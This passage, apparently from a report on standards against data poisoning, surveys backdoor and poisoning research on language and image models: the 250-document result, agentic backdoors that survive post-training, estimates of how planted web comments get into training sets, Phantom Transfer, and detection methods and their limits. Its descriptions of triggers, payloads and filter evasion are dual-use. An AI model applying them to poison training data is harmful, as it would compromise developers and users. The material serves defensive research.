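A hash can show that data hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that nobody tampered with it before then. If an attacker adds a false sentence to a Wikipedia article just before the software copies it, and Wikipedia publishes the copy with a hash, anyone who downloads the file can use the hash to confirm that it matches the published copy, which contains the false sentence.

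Hashes for image lists also need to be computed early. If a compiler first computes them two years after making the list, an image that an attacker replaced in the first year gets a valid hash. Some of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied were years old before anyone computed their hashes, so the protection depended on someone having kept early copies of the images.

A digital signature lets a hospital confirm that a model came from the company named on it and that nobody has altered it on the way, but the signature is just as valid if the company unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text. Carlini and colleagues' defences assume that the people who compile and distribute datasets are honest. For cases where they aren't, the researchers suggest public logs like those used for website security certificates. Users could then check that everyone had received the same list, although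 a log wouldn't reveal poison that everyone had received.

Provenance records help a developer find and remove material from a source that turns out to be bad. But most records identify a source by its web address, which can be misleading. A newspaper may be reliable, but anyone can write the reader comments under its articles, and current pipelines mostly treat an article and its comments as one document. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what was added.

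### Why 250 documents can be enough

Until 2025, researchers usually described an attacker's power as the percentage of the training data they could poison. That made large models look relatively safe. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1% of the data, a training set of 260 billion tokens requires 260 million poisoned tokens, and each new generation of models requires more because it trains on more data.

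Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and trained three models for each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents.

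Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the perplexity of the output, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this didn't protect them. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the smallest model shows the weakest effect at 250 documents, with an increase of about 240 compared with 400 to 500 for the larger ones. At 500 documents, the results for the four sizes are hard to tell apart.

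Two further experiments also suggested that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In one, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot, training it further on a small specialised dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed.

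A likely reason is that the clean documents don't contain the trigger, just as the clean digits in BadNets had no lit pixel in the corner. Training on billions of ordinary sentences has little effect on how a language model responds to a phrase that never appears in them. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, because each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into the same update.

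The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table shows this total as a share of two training sets from the study and of Dolma, the three-trillion-token predecessor of Dolma 3. The last column shows how many such documents each dataset could contain without exceeding a hypothetical limit of 0.001% of tokens.

| Training set | Tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
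|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 1,550 |
| Dolma | 3 trillion | 0.000014% | about 17,900 |

The limit works for the smallest model, because it allows 71 documents and 100 weren't enough to plant the backdoor. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the same limit allows six times as many documents as an attacker needs. If the number an attacker needs stays constant up to the size of Dolma, which nobody has tested, the limit allows about 70 times as many. A percentage limit therefore gets weaker as the training set grows, though a buyer of a large model would expect the opposite.

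A standard could instead limit the number of poisoned documents. But to show that a dataset the size of Dolma contained fewer than 100, a developer would have to find almost all of them, and random sampling would not work when they are so rare.

### How far the result reaches

The 250-document figure applies to one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to learn and in most settings more of a nuisance than a danger. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or get around its safety training, and that nobody knows how far the pattern continues above 13 billion parameters. The strongest current models are much larger.

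Later work supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but not the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model secretly use a software tool when the prompt contained a trigger. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000. Adding clean data didn't prevent the backdoor, and it helped the attacker by keeping it hidden. When there was at least as much clean data as poison, 31 of the 36 backdoored models secretly used the tool on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

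Far fewer poisoned examples were enough in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which covers a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. With five poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about 96% of the time on a model with 7 billion parameters and 25% of the time on one with 1.5 billion. The figure for the smaller model comes from a single run, so the exact gap isn't reliable, but the larger model generally needed fewer examples.

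No single number of poisoned examples could serve as a standard's danger level, because the number needed depends on the behaviour, the stage of training and the model. Within each experiment, though, extra clean data offered little protection, which matters most to anyone hoping that a larger dataset will dilute the poison.

### Whether poison survives later training

After pre-training, the long first stage on web text, developers usually train a language model on smaller, carefully chosen sets of conversations and on examples of better and worse answers before people use it. This post-training might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of it, but they found that more training on clean web text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor.

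The first direct test had come a year earlier, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave the models clean post-training. Three of the four attacks they tried still had a measurable effect. One made the model produce gibberish when given a trigger, and another made it reveal the private text in its prompt. The third, which had no trigger, made the model favor one product over another or endorse a false claim, such as that California is larger than Texas. The fourth was meant to make the model answer harmful requests, but after post-training the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the researchers' measure, although the trigger often made them write incoherently.

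The gibberish attack was the most durable, persisting even when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the data. Their models had seen only about 5% of the text used in a full training run, so the results for more complicated behaviour may reflect weak models as much as strong post-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that backdoors much more dangerous than ones that produce gibberish can survive post-training. They trained models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Only the web text was poisoned, and all three stages of post-training were clean. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent issued a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in the victim's ordinary work without further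 action by the attacker.

With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts containing such a path. The figure was 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. A rarer trigger, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even with the largest agent. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pre-training and the clean one 58.3%.

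A poisoning rate of 0.1% in this experiment meant about 500,000 short documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, totaling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 long ones. The agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. The test shows that the effect of a small amount of poison can survive all the later training, but not that 2,500 documents are enough for a dependable attack of this kind.

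Graf and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they planted comments that had no trigger and simply favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pre-training on data with 0.1% poison, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning cut that difference to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

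Size therefore made the poison less durable in one experiment and more durable in the other. The reason isn't clear, because the experiments used different behaviours, documents and post-training. One plausible factor is that the agents' clean post-training never showed them the trigger, whereas a general preference between companies doesn't depend on a trigger. A developer can't assume either that post-training will remove the poison or that it will leave it in place.

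### From a web page to the training set

Writing 250 documents is easy, but getting them into a training set is harder. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main obstacle and points out that someone who could guarantee that one page is included could simply make that page longer.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on public websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the software that had prepared Dolma 3. The comment survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. The chance that a random page would carry the poison all the way into the training set was therefore

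0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, a scale that automated spam can reach. The real number may be higher, because many sites block bots in ways that don't show in a stored copy of the page, and the researchers didn't post anything on live websites. The number may also differ for other developers, whose filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

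Online advertisements also put words on other people's pages, but they turned out to be useless for planting poison. Their text usually loads after the page itself, so it never reaches the crawler's plain-text copy. The researchers also tested software that rewrites web text before training. It removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, presumably because a false claim reads like any other sentence, so paraphrasing preserves it.

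Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attacker could poison 0.27% of an entire training set through Wikipedia alone, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data they used. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia is only 0.067% of the documents. This smaller share offers little protection if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, as these results suggest, because even a small fraction of Wikipedia's millions of articles is far more than 250.

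### Public campaigns to poison AI

Some people now try to poison training data openly. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026 by people who work in the AI industry, asks website owners to link to pages of false or harmful information so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026). Its aim is to weaken AI models and draw attention to their vulnerability. The person who told the technology news site The Register about it asked for anonymity because they work for a large US technology company involved in AI.

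The 250-document study inspired the campaign. In a passage that appears in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, The Register describes the study as showing that "only a few malicious documents are required to degrade model quality". This is a misunderstanding, because the backdoored models worked normally unless someone typed the trigger, and there was no sign that 250 documents made a model worse in general.

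General damage does depend on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of clean and poisoned language models and compared their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the share of poisoned tokens and Δ the relative increase in perplexity, their results roughly fit

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The simplest theory gives a = 2. Training on clean data brings the parameters to a point where the loss is as low as possible, and around such a point the loss is nearly flat. A little poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε, and the loss then rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues' models didn't follow this rule exactly. Their exponents weren't whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to rare but informative examples in the data.

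Because a is positive, clean data dilutes the damage from a campaign like Poison Fountain. If a were 1, the same poison in a training set 20 times as large would do one-twentieth of the harm. To make up 0.1% of a set the size of Dolma, the campaign would need about 1.8 million documents as long as those in the 250-document study, and all of them would have to get past the filters. Developers can also read about the campaign and look for its pages. No one is known to have measured its effect on any model, but a noticeable decline in a large model's general quality seems unlikely.

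Poisoning campaigns are more likely to work when they concentrate on a few subjects. Pravda, a pro-Russian propaganda network, had 37 English-language articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab, which studies disinformation, expects this to skew models' answers on topics that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. The article count doesn't show how many pages passed developers' filters or what any model learned from them. The prediction is still plausible, because 40,000 pages could be a large share of the web's text about a minor politician or a small town near the front line, even though they are a negligible part of the web overall.

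## Searching the training data for poison

A developer who can't vouch for every source can still examine the data. One person could look through 60,000 images of digits in a few days. Larger datasets need software, which has to find poison without a description of what it looks like.

Most detection methods begin by training a trial model on the suspect data. The developer uses this model only to look for poison, which is hard to see in the raw data. A 28-by-28 image of a 1 with one bright pixel in the corner is numerically almost the same as an ordinary 1, but a network that has learned the backdoor treats the two very differently. Just before it produces its ten scores, the network turns each image into a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, known as features or activations. Detectors look for poison in these lists, which are similar for images that the network treats alike. Tran, Li and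 Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also tried their detector on raw images and found the signal too weak.

### Outliers and wrong labels

The simplest check is to look for examples with no close neighbours. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) applied it to CLIP, a method of training models on pairs of images and captions from the web. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a CLIP model by poisoning only 0.01% of the pairs.

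The researchers trained a CLIP model on the suspect data, drew random batches of 1,024 images, and measured the distance d(q) from each image q to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch (the 16th, say). They then compared that distance with the same measurement for the k neighbours o₁ to o_k:

score(q) = (1/k) Σᵢ d(q) / d(oᵢ)

An image with a score well above 1 lies in an emptier region than its neighbours. Poisoned images tend to score high because the model maps images with the trigger to their own region, away from the clean images. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, most batches contain no poisoned images, so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch.

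On 2.3 million pairs, with one common type of network, the ROC-AUC was about 0.97 for a clean-label attack and almost 0.99 or higher for every other attack. Deleting the most suspicious 10% of pairs and retraining cut the attack success rate to below 1% for most triggers, with little effect on accuracy. Scoring the pairs took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but training the trial model first takes about 100 processor-hours. With a second type of network, the ROC-AUC for the clean-label attack was only about 0.71, but the attack also worked poorly on that network.

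A label check compares an example's label with its neighbours' labels. If 45 of the 50 nearest neighbours of an image labelled 5 are labelled 1, the image's label is probably wrong. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a version of this check for clean-label attacks in which the attacker subtly alters an image so that its features resemble another class. The label looks right to a person but differs from the neighbours' labels. The check doesn't work on ordinary web text, which has no labels to compare. It can also fail if the trial model has learned the backdoor so well that it places lit-corner 1s among the real 5s.

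### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method takes the labels one at a time. Suppose some of the images labelled 5 are really lit-corner 1s. The method has four steps:

1. Average the features of all images labelled 5, and subtract that average from each image's features.
2. Find the direction v in which the centred features vary most, called the top singular vector.
3. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
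4. Delete the images with the highest scores, do the same for the other nine labels, and retrain.

If R(xᵢ) stands for the features of image xᵢ and R̄ for their average, the score is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The method works when the poison is what makes the features vary most. Let ε be the poisoned share of the images labelled 5, and let Δ be the distance between the average features of the clean and poisoned images. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between their averages. If that is much more than the natural variation among 5s, v points roughly along this line and the poisoned images get extreme scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the groups if

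Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. At ε = 10%, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and at 0.1% about 77σ. The method can work with smaller gaps than the proof requires, but rare poison still has to stand out more than common poison.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In most runs, the method removed all or nearly all of them. In one run, 57 of the 250 remained, but the backdoor then worked on only 2% of images containing the trigger.

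The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method deletes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 500 and ten classes, it deletes 7,500 images, at least 93% of them clean. Deleting them did little harm to accuracy in these tests. But the method deletes just as many images from a clean dataset, so it can clean data without showing whether anyone had poisoned it.

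Clean-label poison can defeat the method completely. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, in which the researchers gave the detector the class the attacker had chosen. The detector flagged 135 images in each set. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images, but for most pairs of classes the detector caught none of the poisoned images. Their features overlapped with those of the clean images, so the direction of greatest variation did not separate the two groups.

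### Clustering the activations

A backdoored network gives a real 5 and a 1 with a lit corner the same label based on different features, and the difference should be visible in the activations. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) collected the activations for each label, compressed them to fewer dimensions, and divided them into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm. In their experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different group from the clean ones.

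The difficulty is that k-means always returns two groups, even when all the data is clean. Chen and colleagues proposed several ways to tell whether one of the groups is poison:

- Compare their sizes. Clean data tended to split about evenly, while poison formed a small group.
- Measure how far apart the groups are with a silhouette score, which is high when they are well separated. The researchers suggested a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15.
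- Retrain without the suspicious group and have the new network classify it. If it reads most of the supposed 5s as 1s, their labels are probably false.
- Average the images in each group and look at the result. In one group labelled 0, the average was recognisably a 9.

Retraining and averaging both work by finding false labels, so they don't help against clean-label poison. Comparing sizes works only if the poison is a minority of its class. The silhouette score doesn't rely on false labels, but *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many entirely clean sets scored at least as high as sets containing backdoored images, so no cut-off could have separated the two. The 2021 overview adds that clustering can fail when the trigger is as small as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

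### Tracing a bad output to its source

The methods so far look for examples that are unusual. Tracing starts with something the model did wrong and looks for the examples that taught it to do so. The classic tool is the influence function, which, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, estimates how a model's output would change if the developer added or removed one training example, without retraining the model. In rough form,

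influence of example i ≈ g_outᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i (the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters), g_out is the gradient of the bad output, and H describes the curvature of the loss. Computing H exactly is impractical for large language models, so some methods leave it out and check only whether the two gradients point the same way.

Tracing can be very accurate in easy cases. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned language models on a mixture of 250 openly harmful examples and 4,750 ordinary ones. Starting from a harmful answer, its method picked out the harmful examples with nearly 100% precision.

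Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, worked at a larger scale and with less obvious data. They computed compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight processors. They deleted the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of a collection of unsafe answers. A standard attack on safety training succeeded 37% of the time against a model trained on the rest, compared with 47.7% for a model trained on everything. When a language model chose which 20% to delete by reading the text, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time. Nobody is known to have poisoned Tulu 3, but the experiment shows that gradients can reveal harmful effects that aren't apparent from the text.

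In another test, closer to clean-label poisoning, Reddy and colleagues used models that had begun to give harmful answers on all sorts of subjects after training on insecure code. They ranked 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers. The ranking separated insecure from secure programs with a ROC-AUC of 0.865 for one model but only 0.604 for another, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

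All these methods need an example of the bad behaviour. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't produce one from a backdoored model, so tracing is more useful for investigating an incident than for clearing a dataset before release.

### Reading the text with a language model

For text, a developer can also have a language model read every document and delete those that look suspicious. The developer might tell the model to look for nonsense phrases, harmful advice, or praise of a particular company, depending on what they fear.

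Using a language model to flag poisoned examples works when the poison looks wrong to a careful reader. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an older backdoor attack that uses an invented word as its trigger. The language model caught every poisoned example but also flagged 6% of the clean ones. On a dataset with no poison, it flagged 7.8%. Checking for words that appeared unusually often also caught every poisoned example, with no false alarms.

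A reader who judges documents one at a time will miss poison that is harmless in any single document. A sentence that favours one aircraft manufacturer is an ordinary opinion, and even a thousand such sentences might just be ordinary opinions.

### When poison is rare

Suppose a developer has one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector that catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean documents. That is a far lower false positive rate than the language model achieved. The detector returns about

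0.99 × 250 ≈ 247 poisoned documents

0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents

Only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. A person who spent a minute on each flagged document would need eight years of full-time work to check them all.

The developer could instead delete everything the detector flags. This would remove only 0.1% of the data and leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A large number of false alarms may not matter much to a developer with data to spare, unless they fall mostly on one kind of text, such as medical records or a language with few speakers. With a false positive rate of 7.8%, though, the developer would lose 78 million documents.

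False alarms are a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to know whether anyone has poisoned the dataset. Even if the detector's errors are independent, the number of false alarms will vary by about 1,000 from one clean dataset to another, so an extra 247 flagged documents would go unnoticed. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in four million. To show this with 95% confidence, a laboratory would have to run the detector on about 12 million known clean documents without a false alarm.

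### Phantom Transfer

All this assumes that a detector can catch most of the poison, which it can't do with Phantom Transfer, an attack that Draganov and colleagues published in February 2026. The attack uses short answers to everyday questions to give a language model a hidden liking for something, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The attacker tells another model to have this liking, collects its answers, and discards any that reveal it. The remaining data looks like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. In one item, the question is who wrote *Jane Eyre*, and the answer is "Charlotte Bronte."

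The researchers tried 11 data-level defences, one of which was a control that deleted 10% of the data at random. The others included word-frequency checks, filtering with a language model, paraphrasing every answer, spectral signatures and activation clustering. For some defences, the researchers assumed that the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted.

Even with this knowledge, the language model and the word-frequency check each caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, similar to the share of clean data they wrongly flag. After training on data that the informed language model had filtered, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan as its favourite in 64% of answers, compared with 80% after random deletion. For the United Kingdom, the figure was slightly higher after filtering (56%) than after random deletion (50%).

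Paraphrasing had a larger but inconsistent effect. On the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24% but raised the figure for the United Kingdom from 36% to 52%. The drop for Reagan is larger than the "marginal" reduction the researchers describe. A classifier trained on examples of the poison eliminated a preference for Stalin but not the other three preferences.

The way the data was made helps explain some of these failures. The attacker had already used the same language model, with an explanation of the attack, to remove any answer that revealed the preference, so the informed defender was mostly repeating a check that the data had passed. An adaptive attacker tries to create this situation. Spectral signatures and clustering look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest, but every example in the main datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority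 to compare against.

The attack also requires poisoning a large share of the data. Its success depended on that share, not the number of poisoned examples, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Someone who can only plant comments on public websites is unlikely to poison that much of a dataset. A company that supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset easily could, and its customer would have little chance of finding the poison by reading the data. The researchers didn't test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern that the software missed.

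### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

In *Phantom Transfer*, the researchers already knew that someone had tampered with the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no detector can establish whether data has been tampered with unless it makes assumptions about the attack or the clean data.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the result tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. By the usual definition, this is a backdoor with a hat as its trigger. But a collection of cat pictures could also contain many hats because people like to photograph cats in hats. Since the same dataset could arise either way, a detector that receives only the dataset must give the same output in both cases, and it will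 be wrong in one of them.

Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify the picture as a tennis ball. Huang and colleagues found a similar case while looking for outliers in Conceptual Captions, the 2018 image dataset. Near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appeared 798 times, with no sign that anyone had planted them. The researchers reconstructed a trigger from a publicly released model trained on a larger dataset of the same kind, and the trigger worked on 98.9% of test images.

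Removing such a weakness, whoever caused it, makes sense for the cake, which the network doesn't need. It makes less sense for the tennis balls, because a network needs pictures of them to learn what they look like. Intent also matters to anyone deciding whether to report an attack or stop using a supplier. Provenance records can help developers judge intent because they contain information that isn't in the images, such as whether a supplier edited its cat pictures.

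Khaddaj and colleagues support their argument with examples rather than a formal impossibility proof, but the argument explains why so many detectors fail against at least one attack. Each detector depends on an assumption about the poison or the clean data, which an attacker can try to violate. Spectral signatures and clustering work only when the features of poisoned examples differ enough from those of clean ones. Other methods look for small triggers, so they can miss a larger one such as a hat.

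Their own method rests on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. An effective trigger should be strong, since the model doesn't respond to it without poisoned examples and responds reliably once it has enough. If some natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger anyway.

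The researchers estimated these strengths by training 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. They then searched for the group of images that most reinforced one another and deleted the top-scoring 10%. The table shows accuracy on triggered images after filtering and retraining, for three of their eight attacks. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier method, relies on poisoned examples not helping the network with clean ones.

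| Method | False labels, 1.5% poisoned | Clean labels, 5% poisoned | Clean labels, simpler attack, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 19.9% | 41.9% | 52.1% |
| Activation clustering | 19.7% | 51.1% | 56.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 31.0% | 85.6% | 71.9% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 86.2% | 86.1% | 71.3% |
| Khaddaj and colleagues' method | 85.1% | 84.8% | 84.7% |

Spectral signatures did badly here against false-label attacks, which Tran and colleagues designed them to detect, but did well against one of the clean-label attacks. So the kind of poison alone doesn't predict which detector will work.

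Khaddaj and colleagues' method was the most consistent, but it also had trouble when one attack used more poison. The method trained networks on random halves of the dataset, and each half already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength fell to almost zero. The researchers fixed this by training on random 30% samples instead. A defender who doesn't know how much poison there is would have to try several sample sizes and train many networks for each.

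### A proof that effective poison is detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They prove that any attack that meets their definition of effective leaves a difference that a statistical test can detect, however much computing power the attacker has.

The test compares a suspect dataset with one known to be clean. For an image x and a possible label y, it calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than x fits y. All labels with a p-value above a threshold ε form the prediction set for x. The test does this once with the clean data and once with the suspect data, and flags x if the two sets have no label in common. For a lit-corner 1, the clean data might give the set {1} and the poisoned data {5}. If the two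 datasets are independent and neither is poisoned, the chance of finding no common label is at most

1 − (1 − ε)²

or 9.75% when ε is 0.05.

Much of the result follows from the definition of an effective attack. An attack is effective only if the prediction set excludes the attacker's label with the clean data and contains only that label with the poisoned data, so the two sets cannot overlap. An attack that leaves both 1 and 5 in the set, with 5 slightly ahead, changes the network's answer but doesn't count as effective at that threshold.

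The test did well when the attack was strong. On CIFAR-10 at the highest poisoning rate, with ε at 0.05, it missed 1.4% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. It missed 9% of cases in a clean-label attack. But at the lowest poisoning rate, it missed 48% of triggered images, even though the attack succeeded on 69% of them.

The proof is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' argument because the clean dataset provides the information they say is missing. If clean cat pictures contain no hats, the defender can notice that a suspect collection is full of them. But the defender needs that clean dataset, and Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how large it must be. For a language model trained on the open web, nobody has a comparable body of text known to be clean.

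The proof also covers only datasets with a fixed list of labels, which excludes free text, and only attacks that alter existing examples. Most of the poisoning in the language-model experiments added new examples instead. Taken literally, the proof also excludes the BadNets experiment on digits, because Gu and colleagues added altered copies and kept the originals.

### What this means for a standard

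Every detection method depends on an assumption about the poison, the clean data or what the defender already has, so a standard would have to do more than name a detector. It could require suppliers to state that assumption in a form that others can test. For example, the supplier of a clustering tool might say that the tool finds mislabelled images when they make up between 1% and 30% of a class. A laboratory could then measure how often the tool succeeds within those limits, and also test it on poison outside them so that buyers know what it misses.

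The standard would have to settle whether a natural backdoor such as the birthday cake counts as a hit or a false alarm, because laboratories that disagreed would report different false positive rates for the same tool. It would also need separate requirements for cleaning a dataset and for certifying one. A tool that deletes a million harmless documents along with 247 poisoned ones may be adequate for cleaning, but its results can't support a certificate that the original data was free of poison.

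## Searching a trained model for a backdoor

A hospital that buys a scan reader or downloads a free language model gets a file of parameters, perhaps with a short description of how the maker trained the model, but not the training data. The maker may keep the data secret or may have deleted it, and a dishonest maker could hand over a clean dataset that it never used. The hospital therefore has to examine the model itself to find out whether it contains a backdoor.

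Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 to develop tools that could detect a backdoor in a trained model. In each round, research teams submitted detectors that had to separate clean models from backdoored ones. The first rounds covered image classifiers. Later ones covered text analysis, object detection, software agents that learn by trial and error, malware and network traffic, and finally language models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), describes two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion.

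### Looking for traces in the weights

Most of a network's parameters are weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing through it. Weight analysis means searching these numbers for signs of a backdoor without running the network.

One simple version examines only the last layer. In the digit classifier, this layer has ten rows of weights, one for each digit, and the row for 5 determines which features count towards the answer 5. Suppose a lit corner turns every digit into a 5. The row for 5 then has to respond to the features of all ten digits, so its weights tend to add up to more than those of the other rows. The detector adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample:

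Q = (largest sum − second largest) / (largest sum − smallest)

The closer Q is to 1, the more the largest row stands out. The method depends on the trigger working on every kind of input, so it might miss the BadNets backdoor that affected only images of the digit 1.

A more general version needs a collection of models already labelled as clean or backdoored. For each model, a program computes summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer. A second program, a classifier, then learns which combinations of figures go with backdoors. One TrojAI team skipped the summaries and used the weights directly:

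P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·θ + b))

where θ is the list of the model's weights, and the classifier learns w and b from the labelled collection. To keep this manageable, the team used only the 1,000 most informative weights.

Comparing weights across models is difficult because two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so the 500th weight in one may not correspond to the 500th in the other. For small digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54, close to chance, to 0.87. But models that start from the same pre-trained network already have their units in the same order, so sorting the weights discards information. For one network design in an image round, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

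Weight analysis is fast once the classifier exists. In six of seven rounds, one team's detector checked all the models in less than an hour. Most of the work is in training the labelled collection of models, which contained between 120 and 288 models in the rounds that used the direct method. A hospital would need a similar collection of scan-reading models, built like the one it wants to check. Even then, it would get only a probability that the model has a backdoor, with no trigger to show the supplier as proof.

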